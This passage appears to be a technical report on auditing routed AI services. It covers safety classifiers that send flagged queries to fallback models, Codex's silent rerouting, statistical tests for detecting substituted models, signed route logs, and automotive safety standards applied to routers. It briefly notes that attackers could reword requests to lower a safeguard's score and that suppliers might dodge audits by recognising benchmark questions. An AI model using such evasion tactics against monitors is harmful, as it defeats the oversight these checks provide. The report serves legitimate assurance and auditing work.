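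Anthropic says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmful requests are hard to tell apart from medical research. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months, so Anthropic accepted many false alarms at first and planned to reduce them later. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told reporters as much in June, and that a September update could cut cybersecurity interventions by roughly 60% per session for some users.

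This is a reasonable way to release a risky model, but it means Anthropic expected the router to change soon after testers measured it. If the hospital had tested its triage assistant on Fable 5 in June, with the fallback on, Opus 4.8 might have answered many of the patients' messages. After August 6, Fable would answer most of those messages, and the June results would largely describe the wrong model.

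### Which published scores went stale

| Change | Kind of change | Scores it made stale |
|---|---|---|
| June 11: the safeguard on AI development becomes a visible fallback | Router change | Launch results on AI-development tasks |
| Re-release: new cybersecurity classifier | Router change | June results on coding and debugging, including Mercor's on APEX-SWE |
| By August 7: Opus 5 replaces Opus 4.8 as the biology fallback | Pool change | Blended scores on biology questions |
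| August 6: retrained biology classifier | Router change | Refusal rates and scores on biology and medicine, including the biomedical study's |

How much a score changes depends on the scoring rule. If a share x of tasks moves from the fallback to Fable, the blended score changes by x times the difference between the two models' success rates on those tasks, while the score that counts blocks as failures rises by x times Fable's success rate on them. Blended scores therefore stay accurate longer where the two models are about equally good, which seems to be the case on GPQA. On APEX-SWE, where they were 20 points apart, even the blended score became outdated.

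If the 85% cut applied evenly to the GPQA questions that Fable's safeguards had flagged, and Fable answered them as well as Opus did, the score with blocks counted as failures would rise from 55.56% to about 87.5%, while the blended score would stay at 93.18%. Only a new run would give the actual figure, but the rise is probably smaller. Anthropic measured the cut across its own products, where many biology questions are about everyday health, and graduate-level science questions are more likely to fall in the areas it still blocks.

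Scores can also change because testers revise their indexes. Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 at 64.9 in June and 60 after Opus 5 came out in July, but by then its index had nine tests instead of ten. By September 1, Fable 5's score was 62. Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also gained two points each, so the index had probably changed again rather than Fable 5. The firm had also changed how it reports fallback, giving Fable 5.1's rate as about 4% of output tokens. This isn't comparable to the 8% of tasks in June, because a fallback model that finishes a long task may write only a small part of the text.

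## How an auditor can tell which model answered

An auditor can measure a route's failure rate only after working out which answers came from that route. Suppose the hospital's assistant sorted 10,000 messages and, at Monday's failure rates, got 192 wrong. Model A made 72 of those mistakes and model B made 120, although B received only a tenth of the messages. If nobody recorded which model answered, the hospital knows about the 192 mistakes but not that it should investigate model B first.

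A record that names the wrong model can be worse than no record. Suppose A was down for part of the month and B answered a tenth of the messages listed under A. B fails on 3.1% of such messages, so A's failure rate would appear to be 0.9 × 0.8% + 0.1 × 3.1% = 1.03% instead of 0.8%. The hospital would look for a fault in A and learn nothing about B, its fallback.

### What a route record contains

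A route record needs the query, the state of the service and anything else that shaped the answer. Take the message about a tight chest, and suppose it arrives on Tuesday, after the supplier has raised the threshold:

| Entry | For this message | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | B, Monday's version | Whether existing tests of B apply |
| Router version | Tuesday's, with a threshold of 0.7 | Whether the router had changed since the tests |
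| Score and reason | 0.6, below the threshold | Whether the router followed its own rule |
| State of the service | A available, quota left | Whether this was an ordinary choice or a fallback |
| System prompt and tools | The versions in use on Tuesday | Whether this is the route that the testers ran |
| Switches so far | None, first message | Whether tests of handovers are relevant |

Rerunning the router takes little compute, so if the supplier keeps old versions of it, an auditor can rerun them on every message in the log and check that they select the same models as before. Rerunning the models takes more compute and their answers vary between runs, so the auditor would do that only for a sample.

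### How Codex users discovered a switch

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, Codex did not yet tell users when its cybersecurity monitor had sent their requests to a weaker model.

A week later, a subscriber complained on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), that Codex had become much slower that afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the model listed in the response was gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. The same log entry showed a completed request and no error, so a script that checked only for errors would have missed the switch. In a follow-up comment, the writer said the switching came back even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

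OpenAI's statements confirm how the switching worked, but not the details of each complaint. OpenAI warned in *Trusted Access for Cyber* that, while it calibrated its classifiers, they might affect legitimate developers and security professionals. A post in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* reproduces what appears to be a promise from OpenAI to notify users in every version of Codex when these checks rerouted them.

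Matin (2026) added the notice to Codex's code 11 days after the release. The software now compares the model the server reports with the one the user requested. If they differ, it shows one warning per turn explaining the switch to GPT-5.2. It also detects a change of model partway through a response, so a record that lists one model per answer may not be detailed enough.

The next day, Codex's developers added an event called "model/rerouted" for other software to read. The code change, *Feat: add model reroute notification*, gives the event five fields: the original model, the new model, the reason, the conversation and the turn. At first, the only possible reason was high-risk cyber activity, but *codex-protocol* (2026) describes the event as generic, so that it can later cover other reasons, such as capacity planning.

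The subscriber noticed the switch only because the second model was slower and felt different. A team benchmarking GPT-5.3-Codex with a script that afternoon could easily have published a mix of two models' scores under one name.

### What each signal leaves out

Products now signal a switch in several ways, which differ in who sees the signal and how much it explains:

| Signal | What it provides | What it leaves out |
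|---|---|---|
| On-screen notice | The user learns of the switch at once | Often the exact version; unattended scripts may miss it |
| Model field in the response | A name for every answer, sometimes with a dated version | The reason for the choice |
| Refusal category or error code | The kind of safeguard that stopped the request | Anything about requests that a fallback answered |
| Separate log event | Both models, the reason and the turn | The router's version and score, the prompt and the tools |

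According to the blog post *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, by April 2026 Codex had a notice, a model field and session logs that recorded the change of model. The post also suggests sending a harmless test command and reading the model field. This test would show whether OpenAI is rerouting everything from an account, but not whether it rerouted a particular earlier request.

Error codes help an auditor only when a flagged request fails. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that a flagged request to the company's API can fail with the code "cyber_policy", and that the API's safeguards differ from those in Codex. A tester therefore can't use API error counts to estimate how often Codex switches models.

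Some notices are too vague to help an auditor. In July 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex was returning errors to customers of the code-hosting company GitHub, which announced on its status page that it was automatically rerouting traffic but did not name the destination (GitHub, 2026). Earlier tests would still apply only if the requests went to another copy of the same model.

### Testing a claimed model from its answers

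All these signals come from the supplier, so an outsider may want to check them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) shows how to do this by comparing two sets of answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) considers suppliers who try to avoid detection, for example by randomly mixing in a cheaper model or recognising benchmark questions.

The comparison works like this:

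1. Send the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the claimed model, called the reference, with the same settings.
2. Measure how similar each pair of answers to the same prompt is. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word).
3. Compute D = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).
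4. Shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute D each time, to see how large it gets by chance.
5. Flag the API if the real D is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

Suppose that, for one message, the reference answers "same day" 90% of the time and "routine" 10% of the time, while the API gives those answers 60% and 40% of the time. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.82 within the reference's answers, 0.52 within the API's and 0.58 between them, so D = 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If the two were the same model, D would be close to zero.

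Gao and colleagues tested whether a service's answers differed from a reference model's, using 25 prompts with about 10 answers to each. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power, meaning its chance of catching a real difference, was 77.4% for compressed or watermarked models. It caught every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. They then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 each, and flagged 11. Chance alone would explain only one or two. A flag means only that the answers differ from the reference, which could result from compression or a swap.

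*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to companies that resell access to well-known models. At one reseller, the answers "GPT-5" gave to mathematics and science questions differed detectably from the official model's. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the answers compared.

### Detecting a model that answers only some queries

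The test is much weaker when another model answers only a share ε of the queries, because D is then multiplied by ε². If the API in the example used the other model for 10% of its answers, D would be 0.0018 instead of 0.18. The chance variation in D is inversely proportional to the number of answers, so the tester would need about 100 times as many answers.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that uses ordinary prompts so that a supplier can't recognise the audit. The tester ranks each API answer among many answers from the reference model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

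Detection is harder still because honest suppliers choose different sampling settings and add their own system prompts. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) adjusted both older tests to tolerate these differences. With 200 requests that allowed short answers, neither test could detect a supplier that replaced 10% of the answers with another model's.

Their own method looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. It gives each answer the score

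z = (surprise − expected surprise) / (standard deviation of surprise)

where surprise measures how improbable the claimed model finds the words. An honest supplier's settings shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts one setting, the sampling temperature, to centre them. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. Depending on the model and the kind of request, it flags the service if more than 5 to 8 of the 200 answers do. The number of odd answers grows in proportion to ε, not ε², which is why the method copes better with small shares.

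On 26 honest services, the method's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 10% of answers replaced, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, for less than $0.16 in API charges per audit. It did worst when the substitute was the claimed model's previous release. In one setting with long answers, its detection rate never exceeded 7%, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. This weakness matters for certification because a supplier could easily leave an old version running after an update.

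One service added its own system prompt, and Mei and colleagues' method also flagged it, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones. They classed this service separately from the 26. The flag is a false alarm for someone checking only the model's identity, but it may be useful to a certifier because the system prompt is part of the route. The method requires the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on GPT or Claude models.

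Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, need only text from a trusted service. They ask for random digits or strings, because models have different habits when they try to be random, and train a classifier to recognise answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. If α is the share of unusual answers from the claimed model, q the share from the substitute and f the share from the service under test, then

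ε = (f − α) / (q − α)

For example, if α is 2%, q is 50% and f is 16.4%, the substitute answers 30% of the requests. At that share, the method detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, for pairs of models it could tell apart well enough. It estimated the substitute's share to within 4 percentage points when it already had data on the substitute. It also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of suppliers offering the same model, because they compressed it differently or ran it on different low-level software.

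### Why legitimate routing confuses these tests

A routed product is supposed to return answers from more than one model, so finding a second model's answers isn't evidence of dishonesty. The auditor also may not know what share of answers each model should give. At the hospital, B should answer 10% of messages on Monday and 15% after the threshold rises on Tuesday. An auditor whose estimate of B's share could be off by 4 percentage points can't reliably tell the two shares apart. If the supplier is allowed to choose any shares, the test can only detect models from outside the pool.

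The tests also assume that queries reach the second model at random, whereas a router chooses by content. A request for a random digit looks easy, so the hospital's router would probably send every one to B, and the auditor might conclude that B handles all the traffic. The auditor could also miss a safety fallback. If it answers 1% of ordinary messages, it will answer about two of 200 requests, too few for Mei and colleagues' method to detect.

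The model field avoids much of this problem. An auditor can take all the answers labelled B, run a trusted copy of B on the same messages and compare the two sets of answers. If the labels are correct, every answer in the group came from B, so ε should again be zero. This tests whether the labels are correct, but not whether the router had a good reason to choose B.

### Version pinning, signed logs and secure hardware

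Developers can pin a version by requesting a dated model name instead of a general one, called an alias. OpenAI warns users of its cybersecurity models that the model behind an alias can change and depends on the customer's approved access. Two customers could therefore use the same alias and reach different models.

Pinning takes little effort, but it doesn't by itself prove which model answered. Codex users had selected GPT-5.3-Codex and still got GPT-5.2. Pinning also doesn't stop the supplier from changing the router, the system prompt or the tools, and pinned versions expire. In its release notes of July 31, 2026, OpenAI gave people who sign in to Codex with ChatGPT a month's notice that GPT-5.4 would no longer be available there, though it remained on the API.

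In a signed log, each route record carries the supplier's digital signature and a fingerprint (a hash) of the previous record. If someone outside the company holds a recent fingerprint, an auditor can detect whether anyone has since changed or deleted an entry. This proves who wrote the log and that nobody has altered it, but the supplier could have recorded the wrong model in the first place. Signing and hashing take little computation. Most of the expense is in storing the records, protecting the signing keys and keeping old versions of the router for later checks.

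Hardware attestation can show which software was running. A secure processor computes a fingerprint of the program and model weights it loads, and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer compares this fingerprint with the one for the tested version. The protected program must also sign each answer to tie it to that software. Statistical tests struggle to detect when a provider substitutes another model only rarely, which Cai and colleagues, as summarised by Zhang and colleagues, see as a reason to rely on trusted hardware.

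For a routed product, the attestation has to cover the router and every model in the pool. Otherwise, it could prove that a model was loaded but not that it answered. The supplier needs suitable hardware and has to publish a new fingerprint after each update. Customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer and its security. Even a perfect attestation shows only that the tested software ran, not that it sorted the message correctly.

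### The case against full disclosure

Suppliers have good reasons not to publish complete route records. The records contain users' messages, and the reason for a switch can also be private. If ChatGPT moves a conversation to another model because the user seems distressed, an employer who reads the company's logs could learn about the distress from the reason code alone. Replacing messages with fingerprints helps, but someone can guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint unless the supplier mixes in a secret value.

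The router's scores are also commercially valuable, since a competitor with enough of them could train a copy of the router. Attackers could use the scores too, by rewording a request until its score fell. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card summarises a longer internal report on safeguards and leaves out information that might help attackers. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group used the full report to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient.

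These arguments are much stronger for hiding scores and rules than for hiding the model's name. An attacker can often tell that a weaker model has taken over, as the Codex subscriber did, so hiding the name mainly hurts people who aren't looking for a switch. Naming the model confirms to an attacker that a safeguard activated, but OpenAI evidently accepted that drawback when it added the warnings.

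A supplier could tell users which model answered, give business customers the version and a broad reason for the choice, and show the scores and router rules only to auditors bound by confidentiality. OpenAI already gives its internal reviewers more information than it gives the public, and an independent auditor could have similar access. The auditor would still depend on the supplier for the log, so the auditor should also send messages through ordinary customer accounts and check that they appear in the log. If the auditor sends 300 messages that resemble real traffic, at random times, and the log shows the correct route for all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that the log is wrong or incomplete for less than 1% of that traffic. To confirm the route without relying on the supplier, the auditor would need attestation or a comparison with trusted copies of the models.

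## What ISO 26262 requires of configurable software, switches and fallbacks

Carmakers have long had to certify software that has adjustable settings, changes after release and passes control from one component to another. Their main standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics. It has detailed rules for several problems that also arise with a hospital's triage assistant, although it doesn't apply to one. Under these rules, a router generally has to meet the integrity level required for the worst hazard it can cause. A fallback can relax the requirements on the models, but only if the part that switches to it is simple enough to verify.

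ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which covers software, addresses random hardware failures and systematic failures such as programming errors. The standard excludes the "nominal performance" of the electronics. ISO 26262 therefore covers the hazard if a bug makes a car apply a remote model's answer two seconds late. A companion standard, SOTIF, covers the hazard if the model misreads a faded sign while everything works as designed.

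ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in vehicles more directly. Its scope includes "output insufficiencies" of AI components as well as systematic and hardware errors. It also includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle that can affect the vehicle's safety, so a model on a remote server is relevant.

Both documents are due for revision. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but on October 14, 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on a draft of the new Part 8, which covers supporting processes. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the testing company UL said it expected the third edition in 2027.

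### How a hazard gets its integrity level

Engineers list the ways in which a malfunction could hurt someone and rate each one on three scales:

| Scale | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: fatal injuries, or ones that people may not survive |
| Exposure | E1: a very rare driving situation | E4: over 10% of driving time |
| Controllability | C1: at least 99% of drivers could avoid harm | C3: fewer than 90% could |

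The ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below that, the hazard is labelled QM ("quality management"), and ordinary quality procedures are enough. The level determines how rigorous development must be, for instance in testing and documentation. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that a hazard's level passes to the safety goal that addresses it, and then to every requirement that engineers derive from that goal.

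For example, a motorway assistant might set a car's speed using two models. A small on-board model handles ordinary scenes, and a router sends pictures of unusual ones, such as roadworks, to a larger model on the manufacturer's servers. The worst hazard is that the assistant keeps the car at high speed as it approaches stationary traffic. A crash could kill someone (S3), and motorway driving takes up more than a tenth of driving time (E4). If 95% of drivers would brake in time (C2), the ratings add up to 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, so the hazard is ASIL C.

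How often the software fails doesn't affect this rating. A route with 1% of the traffic can add at most 1 percentage point to a routed product's failure rate, but under ISO 26262 it keeps its ASIL unless the driving situation is rare. If the router used the remote model only at roadworks, and these made up 5% of driving time, exposure on that route would fall to E3 and its ASIL to B. The router would stay at ASIL C, because it would have to keep the remote model out of every other situation.

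### Which level the router inherits

The level that the motorway assistant's router needs depends on what else in the car can prevent the hazard:

| Design | Router | Models | Speed limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is safe only on the scenes meant for it | C | C | None |
| Each model is safe on every scene | QM | C | None |
| An independent limiter overrides any unsafe speed | QM | QM | C |

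If each model is safe only on the scenes meant for it, one wrong choice by the router can cause the hazard, so the router inherits ASIL C. Routed products are usually in this position, because companies rely on the router to keep hard queries away from small models.

If each model is safe on every scene, the router's choice can't cause the hazard. The same reasoning applies to the ceiling for the worst possible router. The router could still do harm in other ways, for example by passing on an answer about the previous stretch of road. ISO 26262 lists such faults, including lost, delayed, inserted and wrongly ordered information, and suggests countermeasures such as sequence numbers. A component with a lower safety level can also delay one with a higher level by occupying a processor they share. To keep the router at QM, the carmaker has to show that no fault in it can spread to the ASIL C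 components, a property the standard calls freedom from interference.

In both of these designs, a neural network must meet ASIL C. That is difficult because many of Part 6's methods depend on engineers being able to inspect the code and trace each line to a requirement. The limiter, which uses the Simplex architecture described below, avoids this problem.

### Thresholds as safety data

An annex to Part 6 covers configuration data and calibration data. Configuration data determine which code goes into the software when developers build it. Calibration data are values that developers set after the build, such as an engine's idling speed. In the motorway assistant, a list of models built into the software would be configuration data, and the router's threshold would be calibration data.

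ISO 26262 requires calibration data to have the same ASIL as the highest-rated software safety requirement it can violate. In a car where each model is safe only on its own scenes, the router's threshold is therefore ASIL C. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 to save on mobile data charges would need as much care as rewriting the router. Developers must also specify the data's valid values, its purpose and how it depends on other settings.

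Developers can verify configurable software with the exact settings they will use. They can also verify it over a range of settings and then show that each new setting lies within that range. The chipmaker Renesas describes the second method for checking its customers' configurations.

The range method would suit the supplier of the hospital's triage assistant, who raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 on Tuesday. Messages scoring between those values make up 5% of traffic, and model B fails on 6% of them. At any threshold in the range, these failures add at most 0.05 × 6% = 0.3 percentage points to Monday's failure rate of 1.92%. The hospital could therefore approve every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 at once, with a failure rate ceiling of 2.22%. Tuesday's change would then need only a check that 0.7 is in the range.

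Replacing B on Wednesday would end that approval, because the 6% applies only to the old B. ISO 26262 requires developers to record known dependencies between configuration and calibration data, and a threshold's dependence on the models in the pool is one of these.

The annex also requires protection against unintended changes. It highly recommends plausibility checks at every ASIL, and at ASIL D it also highly recommends redundant storage and error-detecting codes. These methods would catch a threshold that a memory fault had changed from 0.5 to 0.9, but not a bad threshold that the supplier had set on purpose.

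System prompts are harder to classify under this scheme. ISO 26262 defines calibration data as containing nothing that the software executes or interprets, and a language model arguably interprets its prompt. It would be safer to treat a new prompt as changed software. A router that keeps learning after release is also hard to classify, because the annex calls for developers to verify the values they release. They would have to verify every value the router could learn within its limits.

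### Analysing a change before making it

Selecting a model for one scene doesn't change the design, so it needs no approval under ISO 26262. A new threshold or a replacement model has to go through change management. Part 8 of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) divides this into planning, requesting, analysing and evaluating a change, then carrying it out and documenting it. The analysis has to establish what the change affects, including test reports and other documents, and whether it could make the vehicle less safe.

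This procedure suits occasional changes better than weekly ones. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) proposes a plan for products that change continuously. Early in development, engineers would list every foreseeable reason for a change, such as scheduled updates, faults that appear in use and outdated requirements. For a routed product, the list should also include a supplier withdrawing a model.

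Software can do part of the analysis. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) start from a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They tag the parts of the argument and express each piece of evidence as a measurement or a logical formula. A query then finds which evidence a change has invalidated. Their example is a camera-based emergency brake on a factory vehicle.

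For the motorway assistant, engineers could tag each test with the models, router version and threshold range it relied on. After they replaced the remote model, a query would return all the tests of the old one. It would also return the router's tests if the router had learned to predict when the old model would do well. Tests of the on-board model on its usual scenes would remain valid. But the query would find only the dependencies that someone had tagged, and those in handovers between models would be easy to miss.

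### Models from companies that don't make cars

The remote model may come from a company that never considered its use in a car. ISO 26262 allows suppliers to develop a "safety element out of context" (SEooC), a component for a vehicle they don't yet know. *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (ISO, 2018) includes guidelines for applying the standard to such components. The supplier writes down what it assumes about the vehicle and its safety requirements, and develops the component to match. The carmaker then has to check those assumptions in the actual vehicle, as ISO (2018) notes in Part 8.

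The supplier of the remote model might assume that the pictures come from a particular camera, that an answer within half a second is fast enough, and that a limiter checks every speed. The carmaker needs a list of these assumptions to know what the model requires from the rest of the car. A system card is a poor substitute because it reports how the model behaved in tests.

A carmaker can also qualify an existing software component by showing that it meets its requirements, but the qualification is valid only while the component stays unchanged. Microsoft adds models to its router without changing the version label, so a qualification of that router could lapse without the customer noticing.

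Part 8 also requires customers and suppliers to agree who is responsible for which safety work, at every level of subcontracting. This requirement does not apply to purchases that place no responsibility for safety on the supplier. A carmaker that buys access to a language model on ordinary commercial terms probably takes on all of that work itself, without the access it would need to the model's development.

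### Why two models may not count as independent

ISO 26262 lets engineers split a safety requirement into two redundant ones at lower levels. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), an ASIL C requirement can become one at B and one at A, or one at C and one at QM. Each requirement must achieve the safety goal by itself, and the components that implement them must be sufficiently independent. If the components aren't independent enough, both requirements keep the original level, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains.

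A router doesn't provide this redundancy, even with two models in the pool, because when it picks the remote model, the on-board model doesn't check the answer. To get redundancy, the car could run both models and use the lower of the two speeds. It would then hold a dangerous speed only if both models' speeds were dangerous. It would also slow down more often when it didn't need to, and the carmaker would have to assess that as a separate hazard.

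The benefit depends on how often the models fail together. Suppose each chooses a dangerous speed in 1 of every 1,000 difficult scenes. If their failures are independent, both do so in 1 of every 1,000,000. If the remote model fails in a tenth of the scenes where the on-board model does, both fail in 1 of every 10,000, or 100 times as often.

Shared training data could easily produce that overlap. If both developers bought footage from the same company, and it contained no overturned lorries, neither model might recognise one. Part 9 requires an analysis of dependent failures, and its annex lists types of coupling to look for. Several apply to the two models:

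| Type of coupling | Example in the motorway assistant |
|---|---|
| Systematic coupling | Both models learned from the same footage, with the same labelling errors |
| Shared information input | Both read the same camera |
| Components of identical type | The on-board model is a compressed copy of the remote one |
| Shared resource | One processor passes on both speeds |

Independence is stricter than freedom from interference because it rules out failures with a common cause as well as faults that spread from one component to the other. Running the same software twice is generally not enough to lower the level, because both copies contain the same errors.

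Separate development doesn't guarantee independence either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs, written separately to the same specification, on a million test inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Language models seem to behave similarly. In tests by Shihab and colleagues on four-option questions, the best of eight models was wrong on 39.3% and all eight were wrong on 8.7%. Even if the other seven had guessed at random, all eight would have been wrong on only 0.393 × 0.75⁷ ≈ 5.2% of questions had their errors been independent.

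Two models with shared training data count as independent only if the carmaker can show that gaps in that data won't lead both to choose a dangerous speed, or that something else in the car would prevent the harm. This is hard to show for language models, because their developers publish little about the training data and much of it comes from the same public web pages.

### A simple switch and a trusted fallback

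It is usually easier to split the requirement between a complex component and a simple one that supervises it. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed such a design, the Simplex architecture, so that engineers could replace control software while it was running. A complex controller normally operates the machine. A simple switch monitors the machine and transfers control to a simple, thoroughly verified fallback before the machine gets into danger.

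Aviation has a standard for the same idea, which it calls "run-time assurance". ASTM International published the standard, ASTM F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Its design has a complex function, a component that checks the inputs, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. The complex function needs less assurance because the other components limit what it can do.

The safety argument uses the set R of all states from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. At each check, the switch works out every state the machine could reach by the time a fallback triggered at the next check would take effect. If all of these states are in R, the complex controller keeps control. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. A machine that starts in R is therefore still in R whenever the fallback takes effect, whatever the complex controller has done.

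In the motorway assistant, the fallback is a program that brakes, and the switch is the speed limiter. Let v be the car's speed, b the fallback's braking rate, τ the longest delay before braking starts, and a the fastest that the assistant can accelerate during that delay. The fallback can stop before stationary traffic if the gap is at least

vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / 2b

The first two terms are the distance the car covers during the delay, and the last is its braking distance. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with b = 6, a = 2 and τ = 0.3 seconds, the gap must be at least 87 metres. The limiter hands over to the fallback before the gap falls below that.

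None of the models appears in this formula, so the argument would still hold if the router chose at random or the manufacturer replaced the remote model every week. But the argument covers only one hazard, and the manufacturer would need a separate argument for the risk that a new model brakes for no reason.

The design works only under three conditions:

- **The switch detects danger in time.** ISO 26262 requires that detection and reaction together take less time than the fault needs to cause harm. If the delay in the example grew from 0.3 to 2 seconds, the gap would have to be 160 metres, which is too far for a sensor with a range of 150 metres.
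- **The fallback is safe in the state it inherits.** On ice, where b might be only 1.5, the car would need 321 metres even with the short delay. A fallback that engineers verified only on dry roads would crash.
- **The fallback and switch share no cause of failure with the complex controller.** If the limiter reads the same camera as the models, dirt on the lens could defeat all of them. A limiter that uses radar avoids this, and ISO gives independence between a monitor and what it monitors as an example of what engineers may have to prove.

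### Whether a language-model router can meet these conditions

Language-model products often have more time for checks than the car does. The hospital's assistant can hold back its label until a check has finished, because the label does no harm until someone acts on it. An agent that runs commands as it works doesn't have this extra time. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, took 27 turns on average to flag a run in which the model was trying to build an exploit.

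Recognising the danger is much harder for a language-model router. The car's limiter applies a formula to measured distance and speed, but no formula shows whether the query "Feeling a bit off again" is urgent. Developers therefore use other models as detectors, and these miss some cases, as OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex did. Tests can estimate the miss rate for one mix of queries, but the Simplex argument holds only if the switch works in every state the product can reach.

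Simple rules can still deal with some hazards. The hospital could forbid the label "routine" for any message that mentions the chest, breathing or an overdose, and send the message to a nurse instead. If all the assistant's failures are urgent messages marked as routine, and the rule catches 70% of them, the failure rate would fall from 1.92% to about 0.58%. Engineers could verify this rule completely, but they couldn't write a similar one for the vague messages that make up the other 30%. Fixed rules can also stop an agent from spending more than a set amount or deleting files outside one folder.

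A second language model is a weak fallback because it inherits the conversation, including any mistakes in it, and may behave worse than the main model, as Fable 5.1's fallback did in some respects. A nurse is a better fallback for the hospital, if one is on duty and has time to read the message. Refusing to answer is safe when someone asks for malware but could be dangerous when a patient reports chest tightness.

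Shared causes of failure are also likely when one language model supervises another. Both may have been trained on the same text, and a message worded to mislead one might also mislead the other. If they run on the same cloud service, one outage could stop both. A fixed rule or a nurse shares fewer weaknesses with the models, although all of them may depend on the hospital's network.

I therefore expect the switch-and-fallback argument to work for a language-model router only where software can recognise the harmful action by a fixed rule and the fallback is a person, a fixed response or a safe stop. The safety classifiers in ChatGPT and Claude don't meet these conditions. They may greatly reduce the risk, but testers have to measure by how much, and measure again whenever the router or the pool of models changes.

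### Software identifiers under UN Regulation 156

ISO 26262 is a voluntary standard, but many countries also regulate vehicle software by law. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, applies in the European Union, Japan and other places where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale. It requires manufacturers to have a management system for software updates. The authority audits this system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years.

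The regulation counts a change to configuration parameters as a software update, so raising the threshold in the motorway assistant would count as one. Before each update, the manufacturer has to assess and record whether it affects a system that the authority approved, including whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle. If the change affects the approval, the manufacturer has to ask the authority for an extension or a new approval.

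Software that matters for approval carries an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. R79SWIN, for example, identifies the software relevant to the rules on steering. The manufacturer keeps a register of the software versions covered by each identifier, with data for checking that nobody has altered them. It has to assign a new identifier when a software update requires an extension of the approval or a new one. A comparable rule for routed products would prevent a supplier from keeping an old version label after significantly changing the pool of models.

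The identifier covers software in the vehicle's electronic control systems, and it is unclear whether the remote model, which runs on the manufacturer's servers, counts as part of those systems. If it doesn't, the manufacturer could replace the model that sets the car's speed at roadworks without changing any identifier in the car.

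## How SOTIF and UL 4600 handle hazards that occur without a fault

A router can follow its rules exactly and still cause harm. Suppose a patient with heart failure writes "Feeling a bit off again" to the hospital's triage assistant. The message is short and has no alarming words, so the router gives it a difficulty score of 0.1 and sends it to model B, which marks it as routine. Nothing has malfunctioned, so this is not the kind of failure that ISO 26262 covers.

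Carmakers faced the same problem when they began to rely on cameras and machine learning, because a camera with no fault can still miss a pedestrian in low sun. ISO wrote ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), for such cases. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". The standard covers only road vehicles, but a hospital could borrow its method, which starts from the situations that arise when a product is used.

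### How a working router causes harm

A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. A specification is insufficient when the designers asked for the wrong thing. For example, UL found that engineers tend to assume pedestrians will never cross a highway, although about 18% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen on freeways and highways. Performance is insufficient when the specification is right but a component can't meet it.

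The hospital's router has both problems. Its specification requires it to send easy messages to B regardless of how much harm a wrong answer would do. Its performance is also limited, because a five-word message contains very little evidence of difficulty.

An insufficiency does no harm until a particular situation exposes it. ISO calls this a triggering condition. According to the definition quoted in *ISO 21434 之 标准解读*, a set of Chinese notes on the standard, it is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction in the system and so leads to hazardous behaviour. For the triage assistant, the steps are:

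1. A patient with heart failure sends a short, vague message (the triggering condition).
2. The router underestimates its difficulty and sends it to B (the functional insufficiency).
3. B marks it as routine (the hazardous behaviour).
4. No nurse reads it until the next day, and the patient gets worse at home (the harm).

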